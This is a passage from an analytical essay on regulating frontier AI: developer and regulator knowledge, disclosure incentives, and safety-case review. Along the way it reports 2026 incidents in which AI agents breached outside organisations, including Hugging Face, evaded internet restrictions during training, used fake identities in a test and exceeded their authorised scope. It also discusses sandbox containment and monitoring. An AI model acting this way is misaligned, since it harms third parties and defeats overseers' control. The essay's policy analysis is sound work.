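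The last two would take some of the specifying away from developers. Officials could write a rule like the waiting period now, because it gives people time to study a model without prescribing how. They would still have to define a large jump and decide what counts as using one model to improve another. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models, less than a quarter of the shortest period it wants the law to impose.

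The capability standards would matter more, because whoever wrote them would decide which safeguards were adequate. Mowshowitz raises the same problem about risk reports, asking who decides what they must contain and whether they are good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that Meta or xAI could not easily game, and thinks Anthropic could game one too. He sees embedded evaluators as a partial answer, but says the companies have not yet given them the full access they promised.

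The principles also conflict with Anthropic's bill over the role of the states. The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three laws described above. Amodei now wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow every regulation.

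Some members of Congress reject these approaches. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Congress would decide the acceptable level of risk for such systems itself, and developers would have no safety practices to propose. Someone would still have to design a test for which systems are too powerful, and would probably need the developers' help.

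The table shows the position in early December 2026. In every row, the developer produces most of the evidence.

| Regime | Who sets acceptable risk | Who specifies practices | Who adds to the developer's evidence | Who reviews | Who can make the developer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | The developer | The developer, on ten required subjects | Nobody has to | Nobody has to judge adequacy | The attorney general, with penalties up to $1 million |
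| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | The developer, "in detail" on the same subjects | Nobody has to | Nobody has to judge adequacy | The attorney general, with penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 (framework and audits from January 2028) | The developer | The developer, on the same subjects | A private auditor, on compliance | The auditor, for compliance only | The attorney general, with penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
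| EU AI Act (in force) and its voluntary Code | The developer, subject to the Commission | The Code's drafters for the process, the developer for the rest | The Commission, if it evaluates the model | The Commission | The Commission, with fines, required safeguards or a recall |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | The developer | The developer | An external auditor | The auditor and a board committee | Nobody, legally |
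| Anthropic's draft bill (not law) | Congress, but only for blocking a model | The developer | Registered evaluators | Registered evaluators | A federal judge, at the Department of Commerce's request |
| Amodei's five principles (a proposal) | Public authorities, through the power to block | The developer, within public standards and a waiting period | Official or approved testers | The testers and embedded evaluators | Public authorities, and courts through liability |

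## What AI developers know that regulators do not, and how they have used their discretion

The proposals compared so far mostly assume that developers know more about AI safety than regulators do. Developers certainly know more about their own systems, although in July 2026 OpenAI took a week to find out what its own AI agents had done. But governments and other outsiders know some relevant things better than developers do.

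### Four kinds of knowledge

*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) distinguishes general expertise from detailed knowledge of a firm's operations. A government can learn how air pollutants affect health by hiring scientists or asking universities. It has much more trouble learning how a particular factory could emit less, because the owner has the records, the equipment and the experience. For frontier AI, it helps to separate four kinds of knowledge. The ranking in the table is an interpretation.

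| Kind of knowledge | Example | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about a particular system | How often a safeguard failed in internal use | The developer, by a long way |
| Technical skill | How to get a model to show everything it can do | Developers in general, governments on weapons and hostile states |
| Comparison across companies | Whether one company's safeguards are weaker than its rivals' | Government testers and independent evaluators |
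| Who is harmed | Which services an attack disrupted, and who depended on them | The victims and public authorities |

Developers have many facts that outsiders usually do not see. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company offered them, depending on what each evaluation needed, versions of its models saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible. An official who receives only a finished model and the company's report on it sees almost none of this.

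Good scientists can't make up for facts a regulator doesn't have. In the 1990s, David Kessler, head of the US Food and Drug Administration, wanted to know whether cigarette makers were adding nicotine. Coglianese and his co-authors recount that the agency's chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and learned nothing useful. An industry informant then confirmed that the technology existed to make tobacco without any nicotine, a fact the companies had kept quiet.

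Developers have more technical skill than regulators, but their lead is incomplete. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies. However, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that no private company can replicate the US government's classified intelligence or its expertise in defending against cyber-attacks and weapons of mass destruction. For example, a developer may know how well its model answers questions about a pathogen without knowing whether any terrorist group has the laboratory skills to use the answers.

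Government testers also struggle to keep up with the models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest test of cyber-attack skills, a simulated company network. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in just over five hours, and that a model beat the test the first time AISI used it. AISI's staff were skilled enough to build the test and to recognise original security research they had not seen models do before, but the speed of progress still surprised them.

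AISI is in a better position than developers to compare companies, because it has tested models from several of them. A developer can try out a rival's public product, but it can't inspect the rival's unreleased models or internal safeguards.

Developers probably know least about who is harmed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues in *Safety first?* that tests on a model reveal very little about the overall safety of a product built on it, which also depends on how people behave when they use it. According to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Andy Burnham disclosed in November 2026 that attackers had used AI tools against the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, forcing it to take some services offline. The department can find out which services failed and who went without them, while the company that built the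 AI may not know that the attackers used it.

Developers' greater knowledge is therefore a good reason to ask them for evidence about a system, but a weaker reason to let them decide which harms the evidence should cover.

### What governments can see

AISI had more than 100 technical staff by 2026 and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million. This is nearly two years' budget, though the government will presumably spread it over a longer period.

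Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets about $10 million a year, which the Associated Press describes as roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. Its funding is precarious but its model evaluations are rigorous, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*.

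The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. That number isn't comparable with AISI's, because it includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and because the office also promotes the European AI industry. But the office does not depend on a company's goodwill for access, because the Commission has legal powers.

AISI depends on developers to share their models voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but points out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In 2024, three of the four major developers did not give AISI the early access it had requested to their latest models, according to press reports cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute.

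Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for a limited group of approved partners. It reportedly did not submit the model to AISI for pre-release testing, although it gave similar American organisations access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, says this was the first time an Anthropic model had not been tested in this way. Anthropic did not respond to IT Pro's request for an explanation.

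Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this policy applied to every new frontier model. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, also attributes the Mythos 5.1 decision to the White House. That is possible, but the first reports of the request appeared more than three weeks after that model's launch.

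AISI regained access 17 days after those reports, after the UK's AI minister lobbied for it. By then the models launched on 22 September had been out for 19 days, so it was too late for AISI to test them before release.

AISI lost access even though it has far more money than the American centre, which belongs to the government that had stopped foreign users from accessing two Anthropic models in June. More money would let AISI hire more testers, but it would not give them access to a model that a company or the White House wanted to withhold.

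### Getting facts from companies that lose by giving them

Even a regulator with legal powers has to know what to ask for. Coglianese and his co-authors argue that a company under hostile questioning tends to answer only what the regulator asked. It can also delay a demand for documents by challenging it in court. They think a regulator does much better with a cooperative source who answers follow-up questions and explains how the facts fit together.

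Companies usually prefer to keep quiet, because a regulator that learns what one company can do may require it of all of them. Coglianese and his co-authors model this as a game between two firms that can each stay silent or reveal what the industry knows. In each cell of the table, firm A's payoff comes first.

| | B stays silent | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| A reveals | 8, 0 | 6, 6 |

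Both firms do best if both stay silent, but a firm that stays silent while the other talks gets nothing. Suppose firm A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will stay silent. A's expected payoff is then 10*p* from staying silent and 8*p* + 6(1 − *p*) from talking. Silence is better only if *p* is above 75 per cent, so the regulator can get a firm to talk by convincing it that there is more than a 25 per cent chance the other will.

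If B would get 11 from being the only one to talk, it will talk regardless of what A does. This might happen if a rule would cost B less than A. In the 1970s, for example, makers of aerosol sprays jointly opposed a ban on chlorofluorocarbon propellants. But the S.C. Johnson Wax Company, which had developed a water-based alternative 20 years earlier and used the chemicals in only a few of its sprays, announced that it would stop using them. This showed officials that a ban was feasible.

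If no firm has such a reason to talk, a regulator can create one. In a version of the game where B would get only 9 for talking alone, the regulator could add a reward worth 2, such as lighter enforcement for firms that cooperate. It could also threaten to write a rule whether or not it gets the information, so that firms come forward to try to make the rule less costly.

A regulator of frontier AI could look for a developer in a position like S.C. Johnson's. A developer that already pays for strong safeguards has a reason to tell officials that they are affordable, but also to exaggerate how necessary they are, because a rule that costs it $10 per customer helps it if the same rule costs a rival $20. Mondaq reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned that AI companies lobbying for regulation might be "moat digging", or making it harder for new competitors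 to enter. His suspicion may be justified even when a developer's information is true, so a regulator should check that information against a second source.

Employees are another source of information, since their interests differ from their employer's. They also face the greatest retaliation, and can lose their jobs and their prospects in the industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission prohibits nuclear facilities from punishing employees who report violations to it, and from making settlements that forbid employees to talk to it. British MPs heard in 2026 that contractual restrictions can discourage AI companies' staff from raising concerns, and SCL lists insufficient whistleblower protection among the weaknesses the MPs identified. Protecting whistleblowers would cost the government far less than hiring another hundred specialists.

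Safety cases change developers' incentives more fundamentally, because a company that can't release its model until it has convinced the regulator no longer benefits from staying silent. But *Seeking Truth for Power* assumes, for simplicity, that a firm reveals everything or nothing. A developer writing a safety case can report nine tests that went well and leave out a tenth that went badly, so the regulator would still need informants or a right to see all the test results.

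### What developers did not know

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems that they had no permission to enter. The dates show how long it took for anyone to notice and make the incidents public:

- Agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August.
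- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest of these breaches therefore stayed out of public view for about three months or longer.
- AISI's security team noticed on 28 July that agents had acted outside the limits of AISI's own tests, and AISI disclosed this on 4 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).
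- In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training, as AFP reported.
- On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and had reported the incident by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India.

The Hugging Face case is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that developers know their own systems best. The victim made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. The case also shows a weakness in incident reporting rules that start the deadline when the developer discovers an incident. Under such a rule, OpenAI's deadline would have run from 20 July. A regulator that also took reports from victims could have started asking questions on 16 July.

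These cases don't suggest that a government would have noticed sooner. AISI ran the tests in the third case, so government evaluators can lose track of agents too. The list also leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed or disclosed. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to IT Pro. No court has yet tested that claim.

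Some of this ignorance is hard to avoid with a new technology. According to LBC, Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic told MPs in October that the company considers its deployed models safe but is "learning a lot as we go" about how people use them. AISI thinks the two OpenAI models that solved its hardest test can probably do more than it has measured. If neither the developer nor the best-funded government tester knows a model's limits, letting the developer specify safety practices doesn't fix that, although the developer may be the first to learn more.

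### Different thresholds for the same danger

One way to see how companies use their freedom is to compare the thresholds they set for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes the safety frameworks of 12 developers as they stood in December 2025. The companies worry about many of the same dangers but define them differently. The table paraphrases one threshold from each of five companies for help with biological weapons. Several of these thresholds also cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

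| Company | What the model must be able to do | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help a novice with a basic relevant background to create a known threat | The tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic (since replaced) | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Not stated in the definition |
| Google DeepMind | Help people with low to medium resources enough to raise the expected harm at a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
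| Microsoft | Give a meaningful boost to a medium-skilled person with a known threat, or to an expert with a new one | Not stated in the definition |
| Meta | Let people with low or moderate skills obtain known weapons of medium impact | What other means allow, since the model must "uniquely enable" the threat |

Suppose a new model can help a novice create a known pathogen but not spread it. It would apparently cross OpenAI's threshold, but it might not cross Anthropic's old one, which also required help with deployment. If a rival has already released a model that gives the same help, the new model might not "uniquely enable" anything, and so might stay below Meta's threshold. Meta's rule could let the danger rise a little with each release, because each company could point to models others had already released. OpenAI avoids this by using 2021 as a fixed point of comparison.

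The companies also differ on which dangers their frameworks cover. Google DeepMind's covers harmful manipulation and misaligned models as well as weapons, cyber-attacks and AI that does AI research. Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere, which builds AI for businesses, concentrates on harms such as malicious code, child sexual exploitation and discrimination. Cohere's choice might be reasonable if its models are less capable than the others, but the danger from a model that can do AI research presumably does not depend on whether Meta or Google DeepMind built it.

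METR checked each framework for nine common elements. All 12 describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting a deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to try to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. In this comparison, METR recorded only whether an element was present, not how strong the commitment was, so a halting condition counts even if the company would never apply it.

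### What companies did with their own promises

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic also introduced public risk reports and a roadmap for its safety work, so the new framework isn't weaker in every respect.

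The new condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, but a model with inadequate safeguards is no safer when a rival has nearly caught up. Anthropic could reply that pausing alone would hand the lead to a less careful company, which might leave the public worse off. That may well be true, but the same reasoning leads both companies in a race to release early, so it is a better argument for a rule that binds all companies than for letting each decide for itself.

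OpenAI also used its discretion to slow down several times that summer and autumn, though no law required it to. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training it was using to prepare its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, after further incidents, it said it would pause other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. Reuters reported that it then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

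Anthropic made similar choices. It says it halted external cyber evaluations in August and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Pausing is expensive, so these decisions are decent evidence that developers sometimes put safety ahead of speed. But they followed incidents that had embarrassed the companies, and by then lawmakers and regulators were paying close attention. Caution was probably also in the companies' commercial interest. I would be more reassured if a company held back a model over a danger that nobody outside had noticed. OpenAI came closest when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a problem its own tests had found. Work on the series continued, and AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by early December.

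The release of GPT-6 Astra is a more ordinary example of how much a framework leaves to the developer's judgment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks from any model classed as Critical, the highest level of danger. On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later, limiting the full cyber capabilities to a small group. This doesn't look like a breach, since the framework allows a Critical model to be released with good enough safeguards. But OpenAI alone made the decision, and AISI, which had tested the model before its public release, had no power to overrule it.

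### Ignorance or unwillingness

A developer may fail because it lacks knowledge and would have acted differently had it known more, or because it knows what to do but lacks the incentive to do it. More research and better monitoring can fix a lack of knowledge, but fixing a lack of incentive requires penalties, a competent reviewer or a rule that binds competitors too.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. They calculated that a company that adopted all the best practices already found across the 12 frameworks would score 52 per cent.

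The highest-scoring company scored 35 and could have reached 52 by adopting practices that at least one competitor had already published. The lowest-scoring company could have gained 44 points the same way. Companies can hardly plead ignorance of these practices, because anyone can read a rival's framework. The remaining 48 points are harder to interpret, because no company had written those practices down. They include numerical limits on acceptable risk, which companies may have left out because nobody knows how to estimate the risk, or because critics could hold them to a published number. The method is also biased towards practices from older industries, some of which may not suit AI.

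Wang, Huang and colleagues measured compliance more directly in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023, using each company's public disclosures. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On the promise to protect model weights, the files needed to copy a model, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

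A zero in this study means that a company disclosed nothing that earned credit, and companies may have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. But other evidence also suggests that security is weak. Eleven of the 12 frameworks METR compared include a section on protecting model weights. Yet Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told *The Guardian* in October 2026 that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Part of the problem is that the companies know less about such attackers than intelligence agencies do. Much of the rest is probably that strict security costs money and slows down a company's own researchers.

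The 2026 incidents are harder to classify. OpenAI didn't know for a week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. This looks like a failure of knowledge, but a company also chooses how closely to watch its agents, and monitoring costs money. The developer in the earlier example knew which of two safety practices was better, whereas a real developer can decide not to find out. A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring companies to record what their agents do and check the records promptly, and it doesn't need to know in advance what the records will contain.

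## Whether a regulator can judge a safety case it could not have written

A regulator that knows less than a developer can still do its job if it can recognise bad safety practices, even if it could not devise good ones. Schuett and colleagues assume it can, because they think assessing practices is much easier than specifying them.

*From Principles to Rules* argues against detailed rules partly on the grounds that "we are still far from a rigorous science of evaluations", meaning the tests that show what a model can do. But an official who can't write a good test because nobody knows what one looks like will also struggle to judge a developer's choice of test.

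### When checking is easier than specifying

A developer's claim is easiest to review when a single counterexample can refute it. If a developer claims that its model refuses every request for help with malicious code, a reviewer can refute the claim by finding one such request that the model fulfills, even without knowing how to train a model to refuse. Amazon's researchers did roughly this with Fable 5.

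The number of attempts a reviewer needs to see a safeguard fail depends on how often it fails. If it fails on a fraction *f* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the safeguard fails once in 100 attempts, a reviewer who makes 300 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. If it fails once in a million attempts, the chance falls to 0.03 per cent, and the reviewer would need about three million attempts to reach 95 per cent. Automated testing might manage that many. But more attempts won't help if the safeguard fails only in a situation the reviewer never tries, such as when hundreds of agents work together for days.

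Other flaws are harder to find. The ranking in this table is an interpretation.

| Flaw in the safety case | How a reviewer could find it | Is this easier than writing a good case? |
|---|---|---|
| A claim is false | Produce a counterexample | Usually much easier |
| The developer left out a bad test result | Obtain all the results | Yes, with access to the records |
| The evidence does not support the conclusion | Follow the argument step by step | Somewhat |
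| The case omits a hazard | Work out independently how the system could do harm | Barely |

A careful reader of Buhl and colleagues' sketch could notice that expert opinions don't establish a one in ten million risk, even without knowing what evidence would. A missing hazard is harder to notice because every sentence in the safety case may be true and every step may follow from the last. To find it, the reviewer has to work out how the system could hurt people, which is a large part of specifying safety practices.

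In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face showed why it should not rely on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) alone to contain highly capable models. Before the attack, a reviewer could have confirmed that OpenAI had set up its sandbox as described. But the reviewer would have had to anticipate something OpenAI had not in order to object that a sandbox was not enough. Checking becomes much easier once somebody has listed the hazard. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside the sandbox, and a single success shows that it leaks.

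A reviewer's confidence also depends on factors that have little to do with the evidence. *Gaining Confidence in Goal-based Safety Cases* lists the novelty of the argument, the experience of the people involved and the scale of the system, and notes that certifiers often leave these factors unstated. For frontier AI, all three should make a reviewer less confident, because the arguments are new, few people have written or reviewed a safety case for such systems, and the systems are very large.

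### The effect of arguing for safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a 2011 paper that MIT reissued in 2016. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached. If a company asks its engineers to argue that a system is safe, they will look for signs that it is safe, and they will look in different places than if the company had asked them to find ways the system could kill someone.

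Suppose two honest researchers study whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. One is writing the safety case and gives the model a biology exam, which it fails. The other is trying to prove the model dangerous and gives it a laboratory protocol that has gone wrong, and the model finds the mistake. Both results are accurate, but a reviewer who receives only the safety case would not learn about the second test.

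Leveson's criticism extends to the regulator. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion among safety engineers on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae reports that Leveson suggested safety cases lead regulators to think like the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. This is the more serious problem for delegation, because the regulator is supposed to correct the developer's bias.

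Other writers share the concern about bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is "extremely difficult, or even impossible". *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this bias among four main criticisms of assurance cases. The others are that engineers get too little guidance on building a good argument, that assurance cases depend on the regulatory culture around them, and that they handle uncertainty badly.

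Defenders reply that they don't see this bias in practice. In the 2014 discussion, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect the private engineers whom the American aviation authority authorises to approve designs. A contributor to the System Safety Mailing List's *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* says that the assessors he respects work the same way inside and outside safety-case regimes, and that he knows companies that present the same arguments for the same equipment in both. These informal remarks come from people with relevant experience, but they are weak evidence because an assessor who shares a company's assumptions would have difficulty noticing it.

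Defenders of safety cases rightly point out that any company testing its own product hopes it will pass, whether or not the company has to write a safety case. But under a detailed rule, the regulator chooses the test, so the developer can't pick the one most likely to make its system look safe. Safety cases therefore leave more room for confirmation bias, even if they don't create it.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, consider confirmation bias a credible objection to them. They reject some other criticisms because these rest on false premises, such as the belief that companies write safety cases only at the end of development.

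### Nimrod XV230

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. That danger had been part of the aircraft's design for decades, and its recent safety case should have identified it.

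BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, wrote most of the safety case between 2001 and 2005. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team commissioned it, completed the last phase and accepted the result. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The arrangement therefore had an expert author, a public body with the power to reject the work and an outside reviewer, which is roughly what supporters of AI safety cases want.

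BAE Systems, the ministry and QinetiQ all missed the danger from the duct. BAE Systems had also left about 40 per cent of the hazards on its list open, and neither of the other two noticed before the project was signed off. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise".

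Critics and defenders of safety cases draw different lessons from this. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* says Haddon-Cave's inquiry cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and found a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The paper uses these findings as an example of organisations whose staff write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe. A bad safety case can contribute to an accident by reassuring people who would otherwise have kept looking for hazards. But Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, and insisted that they should focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety.

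Lack of expertise was not the Nimrod reviewers' main problem. They understood aircraft, and a reviewer who read the list of hazards carefully could have seen how many were still open. A government could hire excellent AI specialists and still get poor reviews if the specialists expected to approve whatever they received. With AI, it would be even more tempting to assume that a long record proves safety, because a company can point to hundreds of millions of satisfied users, although even that many users is weak evidence about rare disasters.

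This is only one case, which became famous because it went wrong. It shows that the author, customer and adviser can all fail together, but not how often they do.

### What AI safety cases leave out

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York accuse AI researchers of borrowing the reputation of safety cases without much of the method. AI researchers justify safety cases partly by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That justification fails, the York researchers argue, if the AI version drops the techniques those industries rely on. They identify several omissions:

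- **Design and development.** An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument. AI safety cases mostly concentrate on the finished system, and argue that it is safe because the developer tested it and found nothing wrong.
- **Hazard identification.** Safety engineers begin by listing the ways a system could cause harm. AI researchers have mostly started from a few catastrophic dangers, and it is unclear who should decide which others count.
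- **Risk assessment.** Engineers estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, try to eliminate or reduce it, record what risk remains, and name someone who is responsible for accepting it. They also keep a log of hazards so that nobody forgets an unresolved one.
- **Argument.** One published AI sketch attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyber-attack. It has no argument in between to explain why the evidence is enough.

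The choice of hazards is especially important for a regulator because whoever lists them also decides what the reviewer will examine. A regulator that accepts the developer's list therefore leaves part of its own job to the developer. An influential AI paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues defines a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The York researchers ask what happens when a developer has accidentally trained a system to pursue the wrong goal. It seems odd to call this a hazard only once the damage is likely to reach billions, because the same fault could do less harm in one setting and much more in another.

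They sketch how a better safety argument might address the risk of weapons. The training data contains information that could help someone make a weapon, and the developer can't remove all of it, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Since this works imperfectly, the developer adds another kind of training to reduce the remaining risk. Human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, and someone has to accept that side effect or fix it. A reviewer can challenge each of these steps, but would find it much harder to challenge the developer's reasoning if given only a score.

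Some of this criticism is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend starting a safety case before training and continuing it after release. The York researchers acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss this briefly. The York researchers' own example, an argument covering both weapons and models that conceal their real goals, is an illustration and doesn't establish that any real system is safe. They also accept that many of the numerical methods used in older industries may not work for frontier AI.

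Engineers usually assess risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. If they treat the end of civilisation as infinitely severe, any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, and nobody could release anything. British safety law avoids this by requiring companies to reduce risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. That is workable, but in the York researchers' account the "risk owner" makes this judgement, and at an AI developer the risk owner would be one of its own executives. A public limit on acceptable risk would constrain that executive's choice.

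Another York researcher doubts that better engineering practice would be enough. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, says it is unclear whether these methods work for advanced AI at all. An engineer starts by drawing a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too small, the safety case omits some risks, and if it is too large, the developer is responsible for things it can't control. The boundary is fairly obvious for a braking system, but not for an AI agent that can write software, send messages and recruit other agents.

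### How many bad cases a review has to catch

An invented example shows how good a review has to be. Suppose developers submit 100 safety cases, of which 80 describe adequate practices and 20 do not. Reviewers approve 76 of the 80 adequate cases, or 95 per cent. The table shows how the result changes with the share of inadequate cases they catch.

| Share of inadequate cases caught | Inadequate cases approved | Total approvals | Share of approvals that are wrong |
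|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| One tenth | 18 | 94 | 19% |
| Half | 10 | 86 | 12% |
| Nine tenths | 2 | 78 | 3% |

Approvals become considerably more trustworthy if reviewers catch half the inadequate cases. Catching a tenth is barely better than having no review, though the government has paid for an inspectorate and the public may believe that somebody has checked. If reviewers caught only a twentieth, they would reject good and bad cases at the same rate, so an approval would carry no information. They would have to catch about 96 per cent of the inadequate cases for only one in 100 approvals to be wrong.

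Bad reviewing can also make submissions worse. If developers learn that reviewers catch only a tenth of inadequate cases, some will stop paying for expensive safeguards. If the number of inadequate cases rose from 20 to 40, reviewers would approve 36 of the 40 along with 57 adequate ones, and 39 per cent of approvals would be wrong.

Adding a second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. If each independently catches half the inadequate cases, and either can reject a case, about 77 cases are approved, five of them inadequate. If both look for the same things in the same document, the second may catch nothing the first missed. The Nimrod's customer and independent adviser both relied on the same document from BAE Systems and shared the same assumption about the aircraft.

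Nobody knows which row of the table describes the review of AI safety cases. The share of flaws that reviewers catch presumably depends on which mistakes developers tend to make. Skilled testers might catch nine tenths of the false claims about safeguards but only a tenth of the missing hazards. In a new field, the mistakes that matter most are probably the hazards nobody has thought of.

### Adversarial reviewers and published principles

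In reply to Leveson, supporters of safety cases mainly propose assigning someone to attack the case and publishing the principles that reviewers will use to judge it.

A red team gets credit for finding flaws, so its members have a reason to look for evidence that the safety case's author would have avoided. The UK AI Security Institute's safety case process includes such a team. A red team counters confirmation bias quite directly if it can run its own experiments. If it can only read the safety case, it can criticise the reasoning but will have trouble discovering facts the author never looked for.

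The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases, along with guidance on what a safety case should contain. These give inspectors a list of questions that the operator did not write. If an operator leaves out a standard hazard, an inspector will probably ask about it, even if that inspector could never have designed the reactor.

Nuclear inspectors can draw on decades of experience with reactors that differ far less from one another than successive AI models do. An AI regulator would have to start with a shorter and less reliable list of hazards. It could still require every safety case to cover certain dangers, such as agents attacking outside organisations, and add to the list after each incident. This would be a limited form of specification, since the regulator would set the questions and leave the choice of safeguards to the developer.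 Because hazards usually outlast any particular safeguard against them, the list would also be easier to keep up to date than prescribed safeguards.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* discusses a more fundamental objection from Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they damage people's thinking. He wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. The York researchers reply that a proper safety case is mainly a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. In practice, the difference may depend mainly on whether the developer has to hand over evidence that weakens its argument. A regulator entitled to see all the test results could try to construct the opposite argument itself.

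### AI safety cases in 2026

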